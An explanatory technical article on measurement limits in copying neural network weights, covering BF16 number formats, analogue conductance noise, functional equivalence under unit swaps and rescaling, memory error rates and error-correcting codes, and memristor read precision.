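# Measurement limits and the copying of neural network weights from physical hardware

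## What would count as an exact copy of a network's weights?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it and passes on a result. A number called a weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and then they stay fixed. The number of weights ranges from a handful in a toy network to hundreds of billions in a large language model. Anyone who has the weights and knows how the units connect can run the network.

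Every weight is also stored in a physical object. In ordinary computer memory it is a pattern of electric charge. In some experimental chips it is how easily current flows through a speck of material, and in a brain the nearest equivalent is the strength of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Physical quantities fluctuate and instruments have finite precision. Whether these limits prevent an exact copy of a network's weights depends on the hardware and on what "exact" means.

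### One small layer

Engineers arrange the units in layers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, describe a layer as a linear operation, whose numbers come from training, followed by a fixed nonlinear one. The linear part is y = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and W is a table of weights with one row for each unit. Suppose there are two inputs, 3 and 1, and two units. The first unit has weights 1 and −2, the second 0.5 and 1. Then:

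- y₁ = (1 × 3) + (−2 × 1) = 1
- y₂ = (0.5 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 2.5

A common choice for the nonlinear part is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Both sums here are positive, so they stay the same. With inputs 1 and 1, the sums would be −1 and 1.5, and the first unit would output zero. Suppose a final unit multiplies the two results by outgoing weights of 2 and 4 and adds them. The network's output is then 12 for the inputs (3, 1) and 6 for (1, 1). The two middle units are called "hidden" because they lie between input and output. Most real layers also add a constant, the bias, to each sum. Training sets the biases too, and for the purpose of copying they count as weights.

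### Digits and conductances

Most recent large language models keep their weights in a 16-bit format, BF16, as Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, explain. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent and seven give a fraction, the mantissa. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

with the mantissa read as binary digits after the point. The weight −0.75, for instance, equals −1.5 × 2⁻¹. Its sign bit is 1, its exponent field holds 126 (01111110) and its mantissa is 1000000, because binary 1.1 is one and a half. Seven mantissa bits allow only 128 steps between 1 and 2, each 0.0078 wide. A value of 1.00012 therefore becomes exactly 1.0, an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. That loss happens when the number first enters the format. A later copy has only to reproduce sixteen binary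 digits per weight, which for the 405 billion weights of the language model Llama 3.1 405B comes to about 810 gigabytes. The memory cells underneath are themselves analogue, but the circuits need only tell a few well-separated states apart, and error correction repairs the occasional mistake.

An analogue computer typically represents values by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage or a current, rather than by binary digits (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, 2026). For a stored weight, the quantity is usually conductance, the ease with which current flows through a device, measured in siemens. When the input is applied as a voltage v, Ohm's law (i = Gv) makes the current i equal to the input times the conductance G, so the device acts as a multiplier (*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*, 2026). The currents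 from devices on a shared wire add together, so a grid of devices computes Wx in one step, where the weights are stored.

*All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) maps weights between −1 and 1 onto conductances between 9 and 89 microsiemens (millionths of a siemens). If the mapping is linear, a weight of 0 is stored as 49 microsiemens and a weight of 0.5 as 69. A reading voltage of 0.1 volts then drives 6.9 microamperes through the device storing 0.5. Other designs give each weight a pair of devices, one for positive values and one for negative. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) model a chip of that kind in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, and note that conductance is effectively continuous in many of the materials used. A slightly wrong reading of a digital cell still rounds to the right digit, but a continuous conductance has no set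 of permitted values to round to, so the error stays in the copy.

### Noise

Four readings of the 69-microsiemens device might give 68.5, 69.5, 69.5 and 68.5. This random variation between repeated readings of an unchanged device is called read noise. Programming noise is the error left after writing, such as when an engineer aims for 69 and the device ends up at 68.2.

The standard deviation measures the typical size of such errors. It is calculated by squaring each reading's distance from the average, averaging the squares, and taking the square root. The four readings average 69 and each lies 0.5 away, so their standard deviation is 0.5 microsiemens, or 0.0125 on the scale of the weights. If the noise follows a bell curve, as Rasch and colleagues assume to keep their simulations fast, about two-thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

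Whether 0.5 microsiemens is a lot depends on what one is measuring. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the size of the quantity by the size of its fluctuations, which gives 69 / 0.5 = 138 here, but only 18 for a device at the bottom of the range, at 9 microsiemens. A high ratio means that one can detect fine differences. (The literature is not consistent about this. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, put the noise on top, so that a smaller figure is better.)

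Noise affects the stored weight itself as well as the measurement of it. A device's conductance fluctuates around its resting value, and in many devices it also drifts slowly after the weight is written. "The value of the weight" can therefore only mean an average over a period of time.

### Four senses of "copy"

In a bitwise copy, every stored binary digit equals the original's. This is the easiest standard to check, because one only has to compare the digits. Their physical layout doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compress BF16 models to about 70% of their size and still recover every weight bit for bit. An analogue weight has no digits to compare. Someone can measure it and copy the recorded result perfectly, but that record only approximates the device.

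A copy is within tolerance if every weight differs from the original by no more than a stated error ε, so that |w′ − w| ≤ ε. The term has no definite meaning unless ε is specified. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* models writing to devices with acceptance ranges of 2% and 0.2% around the target. For a device at 69 microsiemens, these ranges correspond to weight errors of about 0.035 and 0.0035.

A functional copy gives the same output as the original for every input, even if its weights differ. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, define this functional equivalence as f(x; θ₁) = f(x; θ₂) for all x, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two full sets of weights. Jagielski and colleagues show that testing two networks for equivalence is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method does it quickly in every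 case.

A behavioural copy, the loosest kind, is a network whose outputs nobody can tell from the original's on the inputs and tests that matter. Jagielski and colleagues, who study how to steal a model by querying it, use a similar but measurable concept called "fidelity". In its simplest form, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two networks choose the same label. They distinguish it from accuracy on the task, since a network can match the original's score while making different mistakes. Training a second network on the same data does not produce a copy even in this loose sense. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the imitator had all of the training data and settings, and the best replica agreed with the original 93.4% of the time.

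### Same function, different weights

The small network above is enough to show how these senses differ. The table gives its weights, two rearrangements of them, and two slightly faulty copies.

| Network | Unit 1: incoming; outgoing | Unit 2: incoming; outgoing | Output for (3, 1) | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −2; 2 | 0.5, 1; 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Units swapped | 0.5, 1; 4 | 1, −2; 2 | 12 | 6 |
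| Unit 1 rescaled by 100 | 100, −200; 0.02 | 0.5, 1; 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Original, one weight off by 0.01 | 1, −2; 2.01 | 0.5, 1; 4 | 12.01 | 6 |
| Rescaled, one weight off by 0.01 | 100, −200; 0.03 | 0.5, 1; 4 | 13 | 6 |

Swapping the units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order in which the final unit adds two numbers. Rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c therefore multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weight by c cancels the change. Both altered networks agree with the original on every input, so they are functional copies. But they look like poor copies when compared weight by weight, since rescaling has changed one weight from −2 to −200.

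The last two rows show the opposite failure. Each is a copy of its own original within a tolerance of 0.01. The error moves the output from 12 to 12.01 in one and from 12 to 13 in the other, where the faulty weight multiplies a hidden value of 100 instead of 1. We can therefore infer little about behaviour from a tolerance on the weights until we know which weights it applies to. If the only inputs that ever occur resemble (1, 1), for which the first unit outputs zero, even the last network is a good behavioural copy.

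Larger networks have the same freedom. Deng and colleagues prove that for several standard kinds of ReLU network, swaps and rescalings are the only well-behaved rules (technically, quasianalytic maps) that preserve the function whatever the weights. Particular networks can have additional symmetries, as *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) discusses. For example, if a hidden unit's sum never rises above zero, its outgoing weight can take any value without changing the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of networks without ReLU, including those in the attention layers of transformers, the design behind most language models. In an attention layer, one can multiply one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and undo the change in another.

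Rescaling and swapping probably don make a functional copy much easier. Deng and colleagues calculate that rescaling removes one degree of freedom per hidden unit. A network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has just over a million parameters, so rescaling reduces the number of values the copyist has to match by only 1,000. Swapping allows the hidden units to be in a different order but removes no further degrees of freedom.

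All this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. BF16 cannot represent 0.02 exactly; the nearest value is 0.02001953125, so the rescaled network stored in that format only approximates the original. Rescaling by 64 would normally avoid this error, since a power of two changes only the exponents. The order of additions also affects rounding. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078125, but starting with 0.0016 + 1.0 gives 1.0, because each small number is lost to rounding when it is added separately. Swapping units in a wide layer can reorder sums of this kind.

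Even a bitwise copy of the weights may therefore give different outputs on a different machine. Yuan and colleagues ran language models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16, and not at all with 32-bit numbers. At one point where two answers diverged, the leading candidates "have" and "know" had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, so a rounding error was enough to reverse their order. These differences come from the arithmetic, not the weights. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the arithmetic and the order of the additions, and the outputs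 of the linear layers were then bitwise identical on three generations of NVIDIA processors. A fair comparison between a copy and its original must also hold the arithmetic fixed.

### Reading, writing and mattering

Reading and writing hardly seem like separate problems for a digital weight, but they are separate for the device at 69 microsiemens. Even a close reading, made with a good instrument and enough time, would leave open whether a second device can take on the same value and keep it. According to Ulmann and colleagues, the conductances that a chip ends up with deviate from the intended ones, so one cannot simply train a network once and copy its weights from chip to chip. Learning tied to its hardware in this way is called "mortal computation". A copy may not need the full value, however. Engineers routinely round each weight to one of a small set of values, a step called quantisation,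 and where the network works as well afterwards, a copy could omit the lost digits too.

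## Why can digital weights be copied exactly although memory cells are analogue?

A flash memory cell is a transistor with a layer that traps electrons. The more electrons the layer holds, the higher the voltage needed to switch the transistor on (Cho, Seo and colleagues, 2024, *AERO*). This threshold voltage can take any value within a range, and two cells that hold the same data rarely have exactly the same threshold. To read a cell, the chip applies a reference voltage between the intended levels and registers only whether the transistor conducts. DRAM, the working memory of most computers, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and an amplifier compares the resulting voltage with a midpoint.

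The read circuit discards the exact amount of charge and records only whether the cell is above or below a reference. A bitwise copy needs only that result, so noise causes no errors unless it pushes a cell to the wrong side of the reference.

### The chance of misreading a bit

Suppose that a cell holding 0 sits at voltage 0, a cell holding 1 sits at voltage d, and noise with a bell-curve distribution and standard deviation σ disturbs both. If zeros and ones are equally common, the best place for the reference is halfway, at d/2. A 0 then reads as a 1 only when the noise exceeds d/2, which is d/2σ standard deviations. The same holds for a 1 in the other direction, so the chance of an error is

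P(misread) = Q(d/2σ)

where Q(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than x standard deviations above the average.

For levels 10σ apart this gives Q(5), or about 2.9 in 10 million. A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits has 1.12 trillion bits, however, and about 320,000 of them would come out wrong. Moving the levels further apart helps enormously:

| Distance between levels | Chance of misreading a bit | Expected wrong bits in 1.12 trillion |
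|---|---|---|
| 6σ | 1.3 in 1,000 | 1.5 billion |
| 10σ | 2.9 in 10 million | 320,000 |
| 12σ | 1 in a billion | 1,100 |
| 14σ | 1.3 in a trillion | 1.4 |
| 16σ | 6 in 10 million billion | 0.0007 |

Memory makers could get nearly perfect reads just by spacing a cell's voltage levels widely, but they prefer to fit in more levels so that each cell stores more data. A cell that stores m bits needs 2^m levels within the same voltage range, so three-bit cells (TLC) need 8 and four-bit cells (QLC) need 16. Reading all four bits of a QLC cell takes 15 reference voltages, according to *RARO* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

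Suppose the range is 60σ wide and the levels are evenly spaced. Eight levels are 8.6σ apart, and sixteen are only 4σ apart. Most levels now have a neighbour on each side, which nearly doubles the chance of an error per cell. Manufacturers limit the damage by labelling the levels so that neighbours differ in a single bit (a Gray code), so an error of one level corrupts only one bit. Under these assumptions, about 5 bits in a million are wrong with eight levels and about 1 in 100 with sixteen, so storing one extra bit per cell raises the error rate about two thousandfold.

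### Repairing the errors

An error-correcting code stores extra bits, computed from the data, that can be used to find which bits have changed. The Hamming code, which Richard Hamming published in 1950, protects four data bits with three check bits and is small enough to calculate by hand.

The weight −0.75, written in the 16-bit format BF16, begins with the bits 1011. Place these in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word, and use positions 1, 2 and 4 for the check bits. Each check bit takes whichever value makes the number of ones in its group even:

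- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Suppose position 6 of the stored word 0110011 reads as 0, giving 0110001. Group 1 still has an even number of ones, but groups 2 and 4 do not. The numbers of the failed groups add up to the position of the error, 2 + 4 = 6, so the decoder flips that bit back. Without the repair, the weight's exponent field would fall from 126 to 62, changing its value from −0.75 to roughly −4 × 10⁻²⁰.

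This code cannot correct two errors in the same word. If positions 6 and 7 are both wrong, only group 1 fails, so the decoder flips position 1, which was correct. Adding an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even lets the decoder detect double errors, but not locate them. Engineers call the result SEC-DED, for single-error correction and double-error detection, and versions with longer words are common in computer memory.

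Flash drives use much stronger codes, usually low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes. Each check covers only a few of the many thousands of bits, and the decoder repeatedly revises its estimate of each bit until all the checks are satisfied. It can also use analogue information about how reliable each bit is. *MCFlash* (Ur Rahman, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "soft" read, in which the chip reads a page twice, with the reference set slightly too low and then slightly too high. A cell that gives different results in the two reads is close to the border, so the decoder can give its reading less weight.

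In *STAR*, Kwon, Oh and colleagues (2025) assume that an error-correcting code can correct at most 72 wrong bits per 1,024 bytes, or 0.88% of the 8,192 data bits. The two-level formula gives that error rate when the levels are only 4.7σ apart.

At the earlier spacing of 10σ, the code has few errors to correct. The 70-billion-weight model fills about 137 million blocks of 8,192 bits, and most of its 320,000 errors are the only one in their block. A code that could correct only one error per block would fail on about 380 blocks. If errors are independent, the chance that a given block has more than the 72 errors this code can correct is below 10⁻²⁹⁰.

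### Checking the copy

Error correction works inside the memory. To check that a whole file has arrived intact, the sender computes a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit, and the receiver recomputes it from the copy and compares the two. A very simple checksum is the remainder when the sum of the bytes is divided by 256. The two bytes of −0.75 are 191 and 64, which sum to 255. The misread bit from the Hamming example changes 191 to 159 and the sum to 223, so the checksums do not match.

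This toy version misses some errors, such as two swapped bytes. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 scrambles the data so thoroughly that a randomly corrupted file would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching the original's 256-bit result. For all practical purposes, a match means that every bit was copied correctly. A mismatch doesn't show where the error is, but the receiver can fetch the file again.

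### Copies of copies

The difference between digital and analogue storage grows when people copy from copies. Suppose that each analogue copy of a weight adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2% of the range. The squares of independent errors add, so the typical error after n generations is 2% × √n, which is 10% after 25 generations and 20% after 100. This case is favourable because independent errors partly cancel. If every copying device made the value 2% too large, the weight would be 64% too large after 25 generations (1.02²⁵ = 1.64). Making all 25 copies directly from the original keeps the typical error of each at 2%, provided that the original survives and does not drift.

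Each new digital copy is made by working out which level each cell was meant to have, then writing that level afresh. An error of 2% or even 20% of the distance between levels is therefore not carried into the copy. Only misidentified levels can accumulate from copy to copy, and error correction removes nearly all of those too.

DRAM depends on reading each cell as a 0 or a 1 even when nobody is copying the weights. Its capacitors leak, so the chip reads and rewrites every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds or less, which is more than a million times a day. An analogue value that picked up an independent 2% error at each refresh would be unrecognisable within minutes.

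### Measured error rates in flash

Ur Rahman and colleagues tested 50 commercial chips with two bits per cell and bypassed all error correction. Fresh cells produced no errors in over a billion operations, because a clear gap separated neighbouring levels. After 1,500 write-erase cycles, 1 to 20 bits per million were wrong, depending on the chip and the operation. After 10,000 cycles the levels overlapped, though the error rate stayed below 150 per million. The experiment used shifted reference voltages to carry out logical operations inside the memory, so these figures are only a guide to ordinary reading.

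Cells that store more bits wear out sooner. Cho and colleagues tested 160 chips that store three bits per cell and looked at the worst page in each block after a simulated year of storage at 30°C. With the standard erase method, that page reached 63 wrong bits per 1,024 bytes after about 5,300 write cycles. They treat a block as worn out at 63 wrong bits to leave a margin below the 72 that the error-correcting code can repair. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, four-bit chips reached the limit after roughly a fifth as many cycles as three-bit chips.

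Wear widens the spread of the levels, while leakage moves them. Suppose that two levels start 10σ apart, with the reference halfway between them, and the upper one drops by 2σ. It is now only 3σ above the reference, and the chance of misreading it rises from 2.9 in 10 million to 1.3 in 1,000. Moving the reference to the new midpoint lowers that chance to 3 in 100,000. When error correction fails, drives therefore read the page again with shifted references. These retries can make an ageing drive very slow long before it returns a wrong bit. Wang and colleagues estimate that pages in old four-bit flash need 11 to 16 retries, and in their emulated drive ten retries cut sequential reading speed by 92%.

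Charge can also leak between neighbouring cells in modern stacked flash, because they share one charge-trapping layer. It leaks fastest when a full cell sits next to an empty one, so controllers combine the data with a pseudo-random string of bits before writing and reverse this after reading. The stored bits therefore differ from those of the original weights, but the drive still recovers the weights exactly.

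Errors are rare after correction. The memory maker Kingston gives typical ratings of one uncorrectable error per 10¹⁵ bits read for consumer drives and one per 10¹⁶ for enterprise drives. Oracle (2020) specifies less than one bad sector per 10¹⁷ bits for a data-centre drive. Taken literally, these ratings imply about one unreadable spot per 900 full reads of the 70-billion-weight model on the consumer drive and less than one per 89,000 on Oracle's.

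Schroeder, Lagisetty and Merchant (2016), in *Flash Reliability in Production*, followed ten drive models in Google's data centres for six years. Depending on the model, between 20% and 90% of the drives had at least one uncorrectable error in their first four years. The number of errors did not rise with the number of bits read, so an error rate per bit read is a poor predictor for any one drive. These drives are old now, but the same is probably true of newer ones.

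An uncorrectable error rarely puts wrong data in the copy. Oracle's drive, for example, reports a read failure and does not return the data from the damaged sector. The person copying the file then knows that something is missing and can get it from another copy, if there is one.

### DRAM and errors that come in groups

Errors in DRAM often don't strike bits independently, although the calculation that gave 10⁻²⁹⁰ assumed they do. *Cerberus* (2026) describes a shift from temporary errors in single cells towards permanent or intermittent faults, caused by wear and manufacturing variation, and towards clusters of wrong bits. In DDR5, the current generation of server memory, most errors stay within a region that supplies up to 16 bits per access. Some errors reach much further. *Unraveling codes* (2024) cites a field study of the older DDR4 in which 9.6% of errors for one manufacturer and 16.7%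 for another affected more than part of a row.

Server memory therefore has several layers of protection. A DDR5 chip corrects single-bit errors in blocks of 128 bits, as *RAMPART* (2023) explains, and regularly "scrubs" its contents, writing back corrected data before a second error can occur in the same block. The memory controller adds a code that spreads each word over many chips, so it can rebuild the data even if one chip fails completely. This scheme is often called Chipkill.

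*Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (2024) shows how much the choice of code matters. With SEC-DED, faults that cause uncorrectable errors occurred 17 times per billion hours of operation for one manufacturer's chips and 23 times for the other's. A single chip would run for thousands of years between such faults, but a data centre with a million chips would see one about every two days. For Chipkill on DDR5, the calculated rate was zero for the faults in the data set, but this does not rule out two chips failing together.

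### Silent data corruption

All these codes protect bits stored in memory or moving between chips, but they do not help when a processor reads the right numbers and calculates the wrong result. Engineers call this silent data corruption because nothing reports an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most of the cases seen in large training runs to hidden hardware defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use.

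The same work found that training on faulty machines can produce different weights from training on healthy ones, even when the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) looks much the same. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also observed lasting divergence of the weights and sudden spikes in the loss. They detect suspicious updates and recompute the latest training step, a method that worked on models of up to 1.3 billion weights. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that during the forward pass, when the model computes its output, the lasting harm came from faults in the part of the attention layers that calculates how relevant words are to each other. Its protection method added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.

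Hardware faults are mostly a problem for the original weights rather than for copying them. If a fault alters a weight during training and the altered value is saved, that value becomes part of the model, and every later copy can match it bit for bit, with a correct checksum. A faulty processor could also damage a file while copying it, but a checksum computed beforehand on another machine would expose the change.

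### Weights fixed in the wiring

In a mask ROM, the manufacturer fixes each bit in the layout of the chip rather than storing it as charge. *Two dies in one package* (2021) shows a vintage example under a microscope, in which each 1 is visible as an oval where thin oxide lets a transistor form. Unlike charge, these shapes cannot leak away. Reading a bit still involves voltages and a threshold, but a misreading doesn't change the stored bit, so the circuit can read it again.

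The start-up Taalas has applied the idea to a language model. Its HC1 chip stores the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B in a mask ROM and uses rewritable memory for temporary data and small adjustments to the model. Switching to a different model requires changing two of the chip's metal layers. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says that one transistor stores four bits and performs the associated multiplication, and that the design is "fully digital", but Taalas keeps the details secret. AMD announced in August 2026 that it was buying the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

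Barring manufacturing defects, every HC1 made from the same masks carries the same digits. These digits are an exact copy of a rounded version of Llama, whose original weights were 16-bit. Bajic explains in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which lowers quality somewhat compared with the model on a graphics processor. That loss occurred when Taalas chose the shorter format, before manufacturing began.

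## How precisely can an analogue weight be read?

An analogue weight has no fixed levels that an inexact reading could be rounded to, so a copy cannot be guaranteed to match the original more closely than the weight can be read.

To find a conductance G, an engineer applies a known voltage V, measures the current I and calculates G = I/V. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current, which fluctuates for several physical reasons, and from the instrument that measures it.

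### Thermal noise and shot noise

*Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (Dalgaty, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2026) attributes thermal noise to the random motion of the particles that carry the current. Shot noise arises because charge is carried by separate particles, which cross energy barriers one at a time.

Thermal noise is there even when no voltage is applied. Its standard deviation is

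i = √(4kTGB)

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the instrument lets through. A longer reading has a smaller bandwidth, roughly 1/(2t) for a reading that lasts t seconds. Take a device of 1 millisiemens at room temperature (300 kelvin), read at 0.2 volts with a bandwidth of 1 kilohertz:

- signal: 10⁻³ × 0.2 = 200 microamperes
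- thermal noise: √(4 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 10⁻³ × 10³) ≈ 0.13 nanoamperes

The signal is about 1.55 million times the noise.

The shot noise formula, √(2qIB), where q is the charge of an electron, gives 0.25 nanoamperes here. This is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that electrons cross independently, and in an ordinary metal resistor shot noise largely disappears. Even with shot noise at this limit, the two noise sources together come to only 0.28 nanoamperes.

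### From noise to bits

The number of effective bits depends on how many levels fit into the device's range. If the range is R, the noise has standard deviation σ and neighbouring levels are mσ apart, there are about R/(mσ) levels, so

effective bits = log₂(R/(mσ))

The choice of m depends on the acceptable error rate. In the digital case, levels 12σ apart gave one misread bit in a billion. (*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* gives 6σ for that error rate, but the levels must be 12σ apart when the reference is halfway between them.) At that spacing, if thermal noise were the only limit, the 1-millisiemens device would have about 130,000 levels, or 17 bits.

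Information theory has a more generous measure, the capacity:

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

S and N are the powers of the signal and the noise, each proportional to the square of its amplitude. The factor of ½ cancels the squaring. Capacity is the most information that one reading can carry when the noise follows a bell curve and the signal power is limited. It is higher than the figure from counting levels because it doesn't require every reading to be right. For the 1-millisiemens device, S/N is 1.55 million squared, or 2.4 × 10¹², so the capacity is about 20 bits.

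The figures are much lower for the device from the first section, which has a range of 9 to 89 microsiemens and read noise of 0.5 microsiemens. Weights spread evenly over that range have a standard deviation of 23 microsiemens, which makes S/N about 2,100 and the capacity 5.5 bits. Levels 12σ apart would be 6 microsiemens apart, so only 14 would fit in that range.

### Averaging, and where it stops working

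Reading the device many times and averaging the results reduces random error. If the readings have independent errors of typical size σ, N of those errors add up to only about σ√N, so their average is about σ/√N. A hundred readings therefore reduce the error tenfold, and each further bit of precision takes four times as many readings.

Averaging repeated readings works only while the conductance stays constant. Suppose the 69-microsiemens device drifts upwards by 0.001 microsiemens per second and an engineer reads it a thousand times a second. The average will be lower than the conductance at the end of the readings by half the amount it drifted during them.

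| Length of reading | Error from noise (µS) | Error from drift (µS) | Combined (µS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 s (one reading) | 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 s | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 0.016 |
| 8 s | 0.0056 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 100 s | 0.0016 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 s | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average of a million readings taken over a thousand seconds is no better than a single reading. Steady drift is fairly harmless, though, because one can fit a curve to it and subtract it. Syed and colleagues did this to isolate the read noise of their phase-change devices, which store a weight in the arrangement of atoms in a small piece of material.

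Nobody can subtract 1/f noise in this way, because it has no predictable direction. Its power at each frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by the frequency, so slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones. For noise between a lowest frequency f₁ and a highest frequency f₂, *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* gives the total as

σ² = (4kTG + 2qI)(f₂ − f₁) + K I² ln(f₂/f₁)

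The first term is thermal and shot noise. The second is 1/f noise, and K describes how noisy the particular device is. Averaging for longer lowers f₂, which reduces the first term proportionally. But the second term depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies, and f₁ also falls as the measurement gets longer.

Suppose K is 10⁻⁸. Between 1 hertz and 1 kilohertz, the 200-microampere signal then carries 53 nanoamperes of 1/f noise, about 400 times the thermal noise. Measuring the device for 1,000 seconds adds frequencies down to 0.001 hertz and raises the 1/f noise to 74 nanoamperes. Longer averaging doesn't help, because with pure 1/f noise two successive one-hour averages typically differ by as much as two successive one-second averages. A higher reading voltage doesn't help either, since this noise grows in proportion to the current.

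Noise with a 1/f spectrum dominates in at least some real devices. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, recorded the current through phase-change devices at 0.2 volts and found this spectrum. Devices with higher conductance fluctuated more in absolute terms but less in proportion to their signal.

Correlated double sampling, a common technique, subtracts a second reading from the first to cancel slow changes. It works well for slow amplifier noise, which can be measured with the device left out. But if the device's conductance fluctuates, subtracting a reading taken without the device does not remove that error.

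### Trapped charge and the 2,048 levels

A memristor is a device whose conductance can be raised or lowered with voltage pulses and stays roughly where the pulses leave it. In 2023, *Thousands of conductance levels in memristors monolithically integrated on CMOS*, by Rao, Tang and colleagues, reported 2,048 levels (11 bits) in a single memristor, a record for any type of memory at the time. The best earlier figure was below 200. The levels were 2 microsiemens apart, from 50 to 4,144 microsiemens. A commercial chip factory made the devices, which carry current through narrow channels in a layer of hafnium oxide.

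To show that the levels were distinct, the researchers held three neighbouring states at 0.2 volts for 1,000 seconds each. The current in each state stayed within 0.4 microamperes, which corresponds to 2 microsiemens of conductance. The fluctuations therefore just about filled the space between levels but did not overlap significantly.

Thermal noise cannot account for a band that wide. It was 0.13 nanoamperes in the 1-kilohertz example, and even a bandwidth of 1 megahertz would raise it only to 4 nanoamperes, a hundredth of the observed band. Rao and colleagues identified trapped charge as the main problem. A defect in the oxide occasionally captures an electron, whose charge repels other electrons and blocks part of a nearby channel. The current drops, then jumps back when the electron escapes. Engineers call these sudden steps random telegraph noise. N traps together can produce up to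 2ᴺ current levels, which blur together if an instrument samples too slowly.

A trapped electron has little effect on the thick main channel. According to Rao and colleagues, it has more effect on the small islands and blurred edges around the channel, which remain after an ordinary write pulse because the pulse ends before they have settled. They removed these with "denoising" pulses, too weak to rewrite the device but strong enough to disturb its least stable parts. Depending on its direction, a denoising pulse either dissolves an incomplete channel or completes it.

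They also mapped the channels with a conducting needle before and after the pulses. In one case an island vanished while the main channel stayed nearly the same, and the jumps in the current stopped. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the needle probes only the surface, as a referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File*. The same referee suspected that moving atoms might contribute to the jumps. The team replied that a higher reading voltage shortened the time spent in one state but barely changed the time in the other, whereas moving atoms should affect both. They conceded that telegraph noise may not be the only source of fluctuation but considered it the largest.

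It is less clear how much denoising helped. The team told the referees that 2% noise before denoising would limit a device to fewer than 50 levels, which is correct if the noise is 2% of the whole range. But the referee who raised the figure had measured it against a target of 148 microsiemens, so the fluctuation was about 3 microsiemens, or 0.07% of the range. If every state fluctuated by that amount, about 1,400 levels would still fit. However, freshly written states varied widely in noise, and anyone copying the weights would have to read the noisier ones too.

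Denoising could also cause trouble for someone who wants to copy an existing chip, because the pulses change the device. The average conductance usually moves very little, but sometimes the team had to tune a device again afterwards. That is fine when writing a known weight, but if the device is the only record of the weight, a pulse that makes the weight easier to read may also change its value.

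### Converters, wires and the effect of reading

The 11-bit readings came from a laboratory instrument that handled one device at a time. When Rao and colleagues used the chip's own circuits to program all 65,536 devices, they reached only 64 levels, because the converters between analogue and digital signals had 6 bits. Spread over the full range, 64 levels would be 65 microsiemens apart, over 30 times coarser than the device allowed. Better converters exist but take up space and power. Speed is also a limit, because holding each device on this small chip for 1,000 seconds, one after another, would take two years.

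Averaging repeated readings does not always improve on the resolution of a coarse converter. If the noise is much smaller than one step, every reading gives the same number, and so does the average. A noisier signal crosses the border between two steps some of the time, and the share of readings on each side shows where the value lies. Engineers sometimes add a known disturbance to cause these crossings, which is called dithering.

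Faster reading usually increases the rounding error. In the converter that Luquin and colleagues modelled, the current charges a capacitor, each full charge adds one to a count, and any charge left over at the end is lost. A faster mode cut the reading time from 127 to 22 nanoseconds, partly by making each full charge in its first phase add eight to the count, but the error in the final output rose 2.6-fold.

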